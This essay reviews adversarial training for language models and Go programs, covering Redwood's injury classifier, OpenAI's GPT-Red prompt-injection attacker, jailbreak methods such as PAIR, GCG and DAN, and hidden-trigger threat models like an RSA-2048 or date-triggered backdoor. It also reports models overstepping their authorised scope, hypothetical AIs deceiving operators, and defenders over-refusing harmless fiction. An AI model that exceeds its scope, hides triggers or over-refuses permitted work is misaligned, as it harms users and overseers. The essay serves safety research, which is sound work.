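In the abstract of a 2022 preprint, Ziegler and colleagues highlighted a fall in unsafe completions from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The baseline classifier achieved this 800-fold reduction with a strict threshold, before any adversarial training. They attributed the result to the baseline, but a reader skimming an abstract about adversarial training could easily have missed this. The conference version's abstract omits the figure and reports how long it took to break the classifiers.

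Adversarial training may have improved reliability on ordinary text, but this test could not have detected it. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3% (a 95% interval). Suppose the final classifier had been perfect and missed nothing. A classifier with a true miss rate of 2 in 2,447 would also get a clean result on a fresh sample of that size about 13.5% of the time:

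$$\left(1-\frac{2}{2447}\right)^{2447}\approx e^{-2}\approx 0.135$$

Even the best possible score would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a smaller improvement would have required far more labelled text, and the team already had at least two labels on each of the 100,033 snippets.

The failure rates in the table are even less certain. The system draws many sentences for a prompt that tends to produce injuries, which gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. The team therefore gave such prompts more weight, up to 100 times that of an easy one. With 50–60% of proposals rejected, the weights add up to roughly 200,000 to 250,000, so one missed injury on a prompt with the maximum weight would have raised the estimate from 0.003% to about 0.05%. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that they probably missed a few failures of this kind and that their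 intervals were likely too narrow.

### Twice as long to break

The clearest gain was in how long contractors took to find a failure. With the editing tool, the average rose from 13 minutes against the baseline to 26 against the final classifier. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the interval on the 44-minute average is wide (31 to 67 minutes).

The team also scaled back its claims for the tool because of these figures. In an earlier informal trial, one contractor found failures about ten times faster with it. In the larger comparison, the tool made contractors about 1.5 times faster at finding failures in the baseline classifier and 1.7 times faster at finding them in the final one.

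Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks that contractors had made against the others. The final classifier caught most attacks aimed at earlier classifiers, while attacks aimed at the final one worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This is good evidence that training removed some failures without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also looked milder, though only one researcher rated their severity. The worst of ten sampled attacks on the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten against the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died.

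Readers of Redwood's announcement disagreed about whether a doubling was substantial. One commenter argued that several successive doublings might add up to a safety guarantee, but that the first is probably the easiest. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unassisted person could not find a failure. A member of the team replied that the team had made real progress, but less than it wanted, and guessed that an unassisted person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure. Most machine-learning models, by comparison, were trivially easy to break.

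The sceptic has the stronger argument for high-stakes use. An unassisted attacker who needs 20 minutes per failure finds 24 in an eight-hour day, and one who needs 44 minutes still finds about 11. The 44 minutes would have to double more than eleven times before finding one failure took a full working year of 2,000 hours.

More encouragingly, deliberate search found failures at far lower cost than random sampling would have. Redwood estimated that finding one baseline failure by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 snippets for around $10,000, whereas a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Most of that advantage comes from searching deliberately, since contractors without the tool needed only 20 minutes to find a failure. But the two methods find different failures. Contractors could write sentences that the generator would almost never produce, and training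 on those sentences brought no measurable benefit on ordinary text.

### Redwood's reassessment

In September 2022, Ziegler published a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under his forum username (dmz, 2022). By then, the team regretted the tone of its original announcement, which it called too positive, and had added a note saying so.

After the team finished the paper, one member used the editing tool to look for something worse than the contractors' examples. In about 40 minutes he produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and the character dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%, below even the strict threshold. Contractors with the same tool had needed 26 minutes on average to find a much milder failure. A single success by an expert doesn't establish a rate, but it suggests that egregious failures were not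 much harder to find than borderline ones.

Quintin Pope commented on dmz's post that GPT-3 could recognise the injury in this sentence if prompted to go through the text step by step. The reply was that a different model's success is unsurprising, because the attack targeted this classifier. The relevant test is how hard it is to find a failure by attacking the model being evaluated. GPT-3 might have failed on other sentences, but nobody in the exchange had searched for them.

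The team also found that the classifier had learned surprisingly little from the attacks. When they counted a snippet as injurious only if the classifier gave it at least a 50% probability of injury, it classified more than 99% of a held-back set of tool-assisted attacks as harmless, although labellers had found injuries in most of them. It did well on this kind of snippet at the strict threshold of 0.2%. Training had apparently raised its scores for the attacks slightly, enough to push many above 0.2%, without teaching it that they described injuries. The team blamed small models and too few examples.

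### What went wrong

According to dmz, one reason was the examples that contractors supplied. Contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, so they moved towards borderline cases. Labellers disagreed on about 10% of the adversarial test snippets, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. A miscommunication with the labelling company had also removed the "Unsure" option from the test, so many doubtful cases were labelled as injuries. The classifier saw few egregious failures in training, so it had little chance to learn to stop them. The team thought it should have rewarded contractors for making the injuries as blatant as possible.

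The team also retrained the model too rarely, only once while contractors were collecting attacks with the tool. Many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, much as an RL attacker repeats an attack that keeps working. Frequent retraining on small batches might have made each tactic stop working sooner and forced the contractors to look for others.

The team's most worrying suspicion was that the classifier had learned telltale signs of the attacks. Text written to fool a classifier tends to look odd, and the editing tool in particular produced strained word choices. A classifier can do better on such text by flagging anything that looks like an attack, without getting better at recognising injuries. It would then take longer to break with the methods it had trained against, but be no safer elsewhere. The low scores on the held-back attacks fit this explanation, though they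 don't prove it. Contractors working without the tool also took twice as long to break the classifier, so it had not merely learned signs of the tool's use. But its training data also included unassisted attacks, so it could have learned the signs of those too.

More rounds might have helped as well. Once the classifier blocked everything that looked adversarial, contractors would have had to write attacks that resembled ordinary stories. The classifier could then have improved only by understanding the text. The team expected the same problem to persist with much more powerful AI. If the attacks are too weak to fool a model, it may learn to defend only against those attacks.

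Dan H, a machine-learning researcher outside the project, called the project's failure "wholly unsurprising" because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had tried and failed to defend against adversarial examples for almost a decade. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best-defended classifiers were still right less than half the time when the photographs were changed in barely visible ways. Dan H thought earlier work on adversarial text was a fairer comparison, and Thomas, a co-author of the Redwood paper, agreed. Thomas said he had beaten a comparable text model from Meta by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed the editing tool to beat Redwood's. This is weak evidence, since it is one person's experience with two different tasks.

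The team did not consider the experiment clear evidence against the approach, because its own mistakes could explain the outcome. It concluded that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily on a hard task while making many mistakes. The experiment left open whether better execution on an easier task would succeed.

### Failures that require competence

The retrospective's last criticism was of the task itself. The classifier could fail by accident because it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury, and even a model that was "trying its best" would sometimes fail this way. In Christiano's terms, these were benign failures. A larger model would have had fewer of them, but that would have taught the team little about malign failures.

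dmz therefore proposed studying catastrophes that a model can cause only because it is capable. An AI that hacks its own data centre and feeds its operators false readings has to carry out a long, precise series of actions, and it won't stumble into them. Avoiding such a catastrophe should be easy for the model in one sense, since it only has to refrain. The team called this one of its core reasons for optimism about alignment. The argument takes for granted that training can supply the right incentives, and a commenter asked what those would be.

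For the story task, the team suggested counting only vividly described injuries as failures, and training the generator instead of a filter. A weak generator would then almost never fail, because it could describe an injury vividly only by chance. Any generator that did fail would have to know something about how people describe injuries, so it should be able to learn to avoid describing them.

Ziegler told Filan that he would also have liked a safety margin, using a narrow definition of catastrophe for the final test and a wider one for training, so that the classifier could make mistakes on borderline cases without causing a real failure. He conceded that even a narrow definition of injury would not make failures as deliberate as the ones that worried him. Redwood did not make these changes, which would have meant starting almost from scratch. The team chose to work first on simpler tasks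 in which a program could recognise the catastrophe.

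## How much more robust does it make current models, and at what cost?

Redwood's project relied on human attackers, and the team retrained its classifier only a few times. By 2026, OpenAI could replace human attackers with a model, GPT-Red, and spend far more on training it. GPT-Red is the largest published case of adversarial training for language models, and it mainly targets prompt injection.

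OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play RL against a varied group of defenders. Its July 2026 announcement says this took computing power on the scale of some of the company's largest post-training runs (post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant). OpenAI then used the finished model to write injections for training GPT-5.6, a model family whose flagship is called Sol. The company keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders cannot use it for attacks.

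### How strong is the attacker?

OpenAI used a copy of an existing prompt-injection challenge to test whether GPT-Red could attack in situations it had not trained on. GPT-Red and human red-teamers separately attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, and the humans found one in 13%.

The announcement does not give the number of attempts on either side, and more attempts give more chances to succeed in a scenario. The target, GPT-5.1, was also an older model that had not been trained against GPT-Red's precursors. OpenAI began that training with GPT-5.3. The 84% is therefore good evidence that the attacker is strong, but it does not show how current models fare.

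In a smaller test, GPT-Red attacked a real system, an AI agent that the company Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation before attacking the live version. It achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This is a single demonstration, but it shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a deployed agent.

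### How often does GPT-5.6 fail?

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A direct injection is text in the user's message that is meant to override the developer's rules. Indirect injections, which arrive in a web page or a tool's output, are the greater worry for agents.

OpenAI measured the 0.05% in environments that it had held out of training, but the injections came from GPT-Red, whose earlier injections GPT-5.6 had trained on. The test therefore shows that the defence carries over to new settings, but not that it works against an attacker that uses different methods. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing Sol's responses, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-Red before using it on GPT-5.6, so further RL could not adapt it to Sol's particular weaknesses.

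The figures for other attacks are less impressive. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Attacks of this class succeed less than 10% of the time against Sol, a large improvement but still far above OpenAI's headline number of 0.05%. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, which reproduces OpenAI's chart of the decline, gives a success rate of about 3.8% for "stronger" injections. If the 3.8% and 0.05% figures are both right, the stronger attacks work 76 times as often as the ones behind the headline number.

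OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the models, includes tests with known indirect injections. Some arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. Others arrive through search results and function calls. Converted to failure rates, the scores are:

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.1% | 57.7% |
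| GPT-5.2 | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 10.3% |

The relevant comparison for the 0.05% is Sol's 9.0%. Terra, a cheaper model, did better than Sol, so the most capable model in the family isn't automatically the most robust.

The table also makes it harder to credit GPT-Red with all of the progress. The biggest improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2, before the first production model that OpenAI says it trained with GPT-Red's precursors. The results for search and function calls are more consistent with GPT-Red having helped, since most of the improvement came after GPT-5.2. But each new model differs from the last in many ways, and OpenAI has not published a comparison between GPT-5.6 and an otherwise identical model trained without the attacks.

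Sol became more robust to injection but not visibly more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing a harmful request. OpenAI tested it against difficult jailbreaks that develop over several messages, with the classifiers that normally surround the model switched off, and it performed about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI calls these results directional because the test is noisy and still changing. A modest gain could therefore have gone unnoticed, though a gain as large as the one against injection probably would have shown up.

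Sol's behavior in ordinary conversations also changed little. OpenAI had Sol write the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then used an automatic system to label the replies. From these labels, OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce disallowed content at about the same rate as GPT-5.5. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Redwood's classifier also became harder to attack without measurably improving on ordinary text.

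All of these figures come from OpenAI, which trained the attacker, built the environments, chose the judges and has a commercial interest in the result. The direction of the trend is believable because it appears in several tests, some of them unflattering, but the exact rates are less reliable.

### Results that outsiders can check

Academic and industry researchers have run smaller experiments on open models, which other people can download and attack. Besides WildJailbreak, their tests use several standard attacks:

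- PAIR has a language model rewrite a request again and again, using the defender's refusals as feedback. TAP does the same but explores several lines of rewriting at once.
- GCG uses the defender's own parameters to find a string of text, usually gibberish, that makes it comply.
- DAN is a fixed collection of role-play prompts that people have circulated online.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training, except for the work by Markasserithodi and colleagues, who used the StrongREJECT score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a harmful answer is specific and convincing.

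| Work and model | Training attacks | Held-out attacks, before → after | Ordinary ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markasserithodi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Rewrites from an RL attacker | PAIR 0.63 → 0.45 and 0.71 → 0.57 on two sets of requests; average over five attacks 0.48 → 0.27 | MT-Bench (graded conversations) 7.42 → 5.50 |
| Paulus and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Rewrites from an attacker that learns alongside the defender | PAIR 45.0 → 7.2; TAP 48.8 → 10.0; GCG 61.6 → 25.3; DAN 36.3 → 10.3 | MMLU (exam questions) 71.8 → 71.8; ArenaHard (difficult user requests) 55.5 → 61.3 |
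| Paulus and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | As above | PAIR 42.5 → 9.1; TAP 49.0 → 12.8; GCG 42.8 → 24.4; DAN 49.3 → 42.0 | MMLU 69.3 → 69.1; ArenaHard 33.6 → 41.0 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Single-message attacks from a 14-billion-parameter attacker | WildJailbreak 85.9 → 21.2; DAN 39.3 → 24.0 | MMLU 73.5 → 73.3; IFBench (following instructions) 31.3 → 31.3 |

Training against one attacker helps against others, but unevenly. The defender trained by Markasserithodi's team improved only modestly against PAIR. On one of the two sets of requests, it refused 11% of PAIR's attacks both before and after training, and the score fell only because its harmful answers became less convincing and specific. The team attributes this to PAIR adapting to refusals, while the defender had trained only on single, finished attacks.

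That can't be the whole explanation, because Paulus and colleagues also trained on single messages and cut PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2%. Their attacker kept learning throughout, whereas the main CHASE result comes from one cycle of attack and defence. When Markasserithodi's team ran three cycles, the average reduction over the held-out attacks grew from 43% to 76%. More rounds against a changing attacker may explain the larger reductions, though the teams also used different judges and training methods.

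Robustness also depends on which attacks are used in training. Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated their procedure with attacks collected from PAIR instead of their own attacker's rewrites. The new defender resisted PAIR well but did much worse against attacks that work differently, and the average reduction was only 28.6%.

On one set of requests, adversarial training made the defender more vulnerable to harmful requests translated into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The refusal rate fell from 92% to 77%, and the StrongREJECT score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider the harm negligible at that level. The result is still a concern for high-stakes failures, because it suggests that training against some attacks can weaken a defence against attacks left out of training.

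DAN prompts are old and public, yet they succeeded 42% of the time against the Llama defender that Paulus and colleagues trained, even though it resisted much more sophisticated attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their own defender is weak against DAN because the attacker settled on a narrow range of disguises. GCG also remained fairly effective against the Llama defender, but Paulus and colleagues aimed only to defend against attacks in readable language.

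Comparisons between rows are risky. Before any adversarial training, the same Qwen model had an attack success rate of 69.6% on WildJailbreak in tests by Paulus's team and 85.9% in tests by Bullwinkel's, probably because the teams used different judges. A similar discrepancy undermines Bullwinkel's comparison of the teams' defenders on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Bullwinkel's team reports that its defender complies with 93.6–95.6% of the prompts and Paulus's with 81.2%, but the untrained model complied with 95.6% in Bullwinkel's tests and 82.4% in Paulus's. Each defender therefore lost at most two percentage points from its own baseline.

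### Letting agents find the repair

In the work described so far, people designed the training method and a model supplied the attacks. Researchers at Anthropic have begun to automate the design as well. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that finetunes a model to reduce a given safety failure, such as sycophancy or a type of jailbreak. The agent outperformed methods that did not adapt to their results.

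*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a larger experiment on ten failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and power seeking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method and write a short paper about it. A monitor then inspected the code for shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.

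The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not make up for neglecting one kind of jailbreak by doing very well on another.

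This differs from the loop described earlier because the agents search for training methods and the benchmarks supply the difficult inputs, but varied inputs matter in both. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. When they optimised for several, the best method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case to Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Petri is the cleaner test because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to examine further.

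For deception, the best automated method closed 85% of the gap and the best human idea closed 20%, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal and could not test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. The experiment does show that the automated search is cheap. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the GPUs. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200, at the $150 an hour the team paid.

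The method needs a benchmark that measures the failure. Most of the target models were small, with two to seven billion parameters, but the team also ran agents for a week on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together. Those agents optimised Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

Anthropic's Anvil, announced in November 2026, automates the attacker's role by using Claude to look for weaknesses in the safeguards around Anthropic's models. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology news article from 智东西, reports the following figures from Anthropic. In biology, Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than human testers had in 23 of 24 test combinations, and tied in the other. In cybersecurity, it got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and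 three and a half hours. In information security, it needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

For comparison, participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, spent 430 hours over seven weeks testing a biological-safety classifier. They found a serious jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three more. Anvil's speed matters for adversarial training because defenders need new attacks to learn from. But these results measure only attacks, so they don't show how much harder the same search becomes after Anthropic repairs what Anvil found.

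### The bill for compute

Small experiments are affordable. Paulus and colleagues used 16 GPUs for at most 48 hours per run, or 768 GPU-hours. GPT-Red's training run was on the scale of OpenAI's largest post-training efforts, which few organisations can afford. Part of that expense can be spread over several models, because one attacker can generate training data for all of them.

Searching for attacks takes a lot of compute, even without training on them. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, an older GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which are attacks that work on many different requests. The search tested the whole safety system, including the classifiers around the model. OpenAI plans to continue automated attacks for as long as the models are in use.

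### Refusals and lost ability

A defender can resist attacks by becoming less useful. In an unusually clear case, Markasserithodi and colleagues' defender complied with only 44.4% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Paulus's team measured 84.4% compliance for the same Llama model without adversarial training, although they used a different judge. The defender answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures, but only 8% of harmless questions set in games or fiction.

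This seems to have happened because the attacker had learned to disguise harmful requests, usually as fiction, and the defender learned to refuse fiction in response. Redwood had suspected that its classifier learned a similar shortcut. Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge that their defender responds to the framing of a request rather than the user's intent, but they argue that this trade-off may be worthwhile because so many real jailbreaks use role-play.

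Their abstract accurately reports a false-refusal rate of 0%, but that figure comes from 100 held-out prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests that also supplied the harmless examples for training. A developer who saw only that number could easily misread it as showing that the model doesn't over-refuse.

Tests designed to catch over-refusal can give opposite results for the same model. XSTest and the harmless prompts from WildJailbreak contain different kinds of questions that look suspicious. After adversarial training, the Llama defender from Paulus and colleagues complied with slightly more of the XSTest questions (88.0%, up from 84.4%) but far fewer of the WildJailbreak ones (69.9%, down from 98.8%).

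In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) measured the tradeoff between reducing harmful help and answering harmless requests in a small experiment without an adversarial attacker. They gave a coding agent 12 hours to restore the safety of a Gemma model whose refusals had been removed. The repaired model gave harmful help in 1 of 663 judgments, compared with 26 for Google's official release. It also refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgments, compared with 8 for the official release and none for the starting model. The increase of seven percentage points over the starting model exceeded the five-point limit Skye and Eam had set in advance, although the repaired model had stayed within that limit on the questions used during development.

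Loss of ability looks more avoidable. In the CHASE experiment, the MT-Bench score fell by about a quarter, mostly in categories that need reasoning, while coding was largely unaffected. The other defenders in the table kept almost the same MMLU scores, and those from Paulus's team scored higher on ArenaHard than before. The choice of method seems to matter more than adversarial training itself. When Paulus and colleagues trained a Llama model with Self-RedTeam, a rival method that uses one model for both roles, its ArenaHard score fell from 33.6 to 13.6. They ran Self-RedTeam's public code themselves, and its inventors might have got better results.

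OpenAI claims to have avoided both problems. It says in its announcement that it tested general capabilities and designed its own over-refusal tasks, and that all normal capabilities "remain unaffected". It published no scores with this claim. Some capability results in the system card are better than before. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical work, Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8. But Sol could have gained eleven points from other improvements and lost two to adversarial training, which would produce about the same difference. The academic results make OpenAI's claim plausible, but checking it would require comparing the same model trained with and without GPT-Red's attacks.

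Users do notice the drawbacks of safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse for hacking block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity with GPT-5.6 Sol as with earlier models. The company acknowledges that they also get in the way of legitimate users, and it offers an easy way to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This disruption is in addition to any drawbacks of adversarial training.

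### GPT-6.1 Astra

An agent that resists outside attackers may still exceed its limits when nobody is attacking. OpenAI reports in the same system card that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended during coding work more often than GPT-5.5, including by taking actions nobody asked for. The rates were low, but they rose in the same generation that resistance to injection greatly improved.

This kind of failure stopped a release in September 2026. OpenAI shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. How much adversarial training the model had received against this failure is not public, so we can't tell from the decision whether the method failed or OpenAI had not applied it to the right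 problem. The hold did not cover every GPT-6.1 model, and by November Skye and Eam were using GPT-6.1 Sol as the coding agent in their experiment.

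## Why can the search miss the failures that matter, and does searching inside the model help?

Adversarial training can fix a failure only if the attacker finds it or finds a similar failure whose fix generalises to it. Coverage is the share of failure-causing inputs that the search reaches, and there is a simple argument that it will always be incomplete. The attacker reaches only part of the input space, but people also use the model on inputs outside that part. Some of those inputs cause failures that training didn't fix.

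Let *F* be the set of inputs on which the defender fails before training, *A* the ones the attacker finds, and *G* the ones that training on *A* fixes by generalisation. If training introduces no new failures, the chance that an input in use causes one is

$$P_{x\sim\text{use}}\big(x\in F\setminus(A\cup G)\big).$$

The dispute is about *G*, since few people would dispute that *A* is small given how many prompts are possible. The coverage argument also assumes that generalisation won't reach what the search misses. That assumption is empirical, and it may hold for some kinds of failure but not others.

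### How hard is the next failure to find?

Christiano illustrates the pessimistic view by supposing that the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 25th failure would then take about 13 months to find, and the 35th more than a thousand years. A thousand machines searching in parallel would find only ten more failures in those 13 months than a single machine would. Christiano expects the world to be many times more complex than any training procedure, and therefore to reveal kinds of failure that the search missed.

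The doubling is an assumption. The coverage argument also assumes that each failure needs its own correction, and the main objection is that this is too pessimistic. Suppose each correction also removed the next nine failures on the list. The search would find the 1st, 11th and 21st within a month, and training on those three would clear the first 30. The 31st would then take 68 years to find, whereas without generalisation the 26th would take about two years.

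Defenders often resist attacks they never trained on, so adversarial training generalises to some extent. But most tests of this use attacks designed before the defender existed. Paulus and colleagues also tested the finished Qwen defender against their own trained attacker, which succeeded on 11.3% of harmful requests, down from 55.6% before adversarial training. That is a large improvement, but the defender had trained alongside this attacker, so it had ample opportunity to adapt to its attacks.

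A more decisive test is to freeze the finished defender, train a new attacker against it from a different starting point, and measure how much effort it takes to find the next failure. If the corrections generalise well, that effort should rise much faster than the effort spent on defence, and the remaining failures should look unlike the old ones. If the corrections generalise poorly, the new attacker should soon succeed with a slight variation on an old attack.

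The history of image classifiers partly supports the pessimists. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of models with certified robustness, defences tend to target specific attacks and typically do not resist other kinds. For example, adversarial training stopped attacks that altered an image in a single step, and researchers then developed attacks that took many steps. But Mądry's team later trained against many-step attacks with considerable success, so a defence can remain useful beyond the attack that prompted it if the search used in training is strong enough.

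### A test in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial training on programs that play the board game Go. They chose Go because it should favour the defender. The best programs are far stronger than any person, an opponent can make only legal moves, and beating hostile opponents is the whole task, so robustness need not reduce ability.

The team also knew which weakness to start with. By December 2022, Wang and colleagues had trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe, and the attacker captures it. The attacker otherwise plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, and a novice can easily learn to defend against the trick.

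KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, which resembles adversarial training. In theory, idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues suspect that in practice an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning gives a program little reason to explore, so neither side exploits a blind spot they share.

The researchers tested three defences, each time training new attackers against a frozen copy of the defender. The attackers could query the defender's network but not read its parameters. The Go program KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the amount of lookahead, counted in "visits", affects how hard it is to beat. It already plays better than any person at about 64 visits.

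In December 2022, KataGo's developer introduced the first defence by starting a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from hand-built positions containing the ring. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but new attackers beat it. One used a slightly different ring. Another used an unrelated trick in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. Training this "gift" attacker took only 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

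The developer then added positions from both new attackers to the training data. Another ring attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

For the second defence, the team alternated between training an attacker and training the Go defender for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It usually learned to beat that attacker more than 95% of the time. It also kept beating all the earlier attackers, so it wasn't losing old defences as it learned new ones. Other teams have also used saved earlier versions to check for progress.

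Even so, the ninth attacker won 42% of its games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. The team also trained an attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's compute.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. The team therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached top human strength and won two of three games against professionals, but a new ring attacker beat it 78% of the time. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

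| Defence | New attacker | Defender's lookahead (visits) | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
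| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. More lookahead cut the ring attacker's win rate from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's account for general readers. The separately trained attacker stalled at a 4% win rate against the nine-round defender at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97% of games against undefended KataGo at the same setting. At low lookahead, however, the new attacker learned to beat the defender sooner than the original had learned to beat undefended KataGo.

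An attacker's failure to improve is weak evidence that the defender is safe. The ninth attacker won 42% of games when the defender had sixteen times the lookahead, so the 4% result at 4,096 visits doesn't show that the defender was nearly safe. Three of the attackers from the nine rounds also did poorly against the defenders they trained on. The team thinks they had got stuck, since the ninth attacker went on to beat every defender in the series.

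The result supports the pessimistic view of generalisation. Apart from the gift, the reliable new attacks were all versions of the ring, differing in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person who understands the ring attack can handle these variations about equally well, but the network's corrections did not extend smoothly from one to the next.

A later design combines convolutional and transformer layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that such a network is better at recognising ring positions and resisting Wang's attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. Resisting the original attacker is also the easier standard, and KataGo met it with a few hand-built positions.

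Go may be a poor guide to language models in one respect, because KataGo loses by misunderstanding the position. That is a benign failure in Christiano's sense, whereas his hopes for adversarial training concern malign ones. It may be easier to train a competent model to refrain from an attack than to teach KataGo what a ring is. The Go experiments did not test this, but they are strong evidence against the assumption that a very capable system needs only a few examples of its own mistakes to correct them.

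### Easy to check, impossible to construct

In Go, the attacker could play out any position its search turned up, but some failures may depend on inputs that no attacker can produce, however much information it has about the defender.

Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. A computer could confirm the primes almost instantly by multiplying them together, but finding them is far beyond any known method on existing machines. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two primes, in which case it does something catastrophic. The primes need not be stored in the model, because it only has to check whether numbers in the input multiply to RSA-2048. An attacker could read the model's parameters, understand the rule perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers it. RL would then have no failure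 to penalise. If somebody factored the number years later and the primes appeared in the model's input, the model would fail in use.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger, who developed Christiano's ideas at OpenAI, extends the example to any condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about. His more realistic case is a model that waits for a date, such as 2030. An attacker could easily expose a crude version of this rule by typing "2030" into a prompt. A more careful model might wait until it saw many consistent signs of events after its training, such as news reports, software versions and the results of its own web searches. The attacker would have to fake these signs convincingly, but real ones will eventually appear as time passes.

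The RSA rule is contrived, and the problem arises in this form only if a model checks for such a condition. Researchers have planted simpler triggers in models to see whether training removes them, but we can't learn from a planted trigger how often ordinary training would produce one. The RSA example shows only that understanding the defender perfectly does not guarantee finding an input that makes it fail.

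It also illustrates Christiano's point about where to look for malign failures, because the model has to check every training input for the primes even though it never misbehaves on those inputs.

### Two theorems about what a search can reach

Theorists have proved results that seem to settle the matter against the defender, though both depend on assumptions that trained models may not satisfy.

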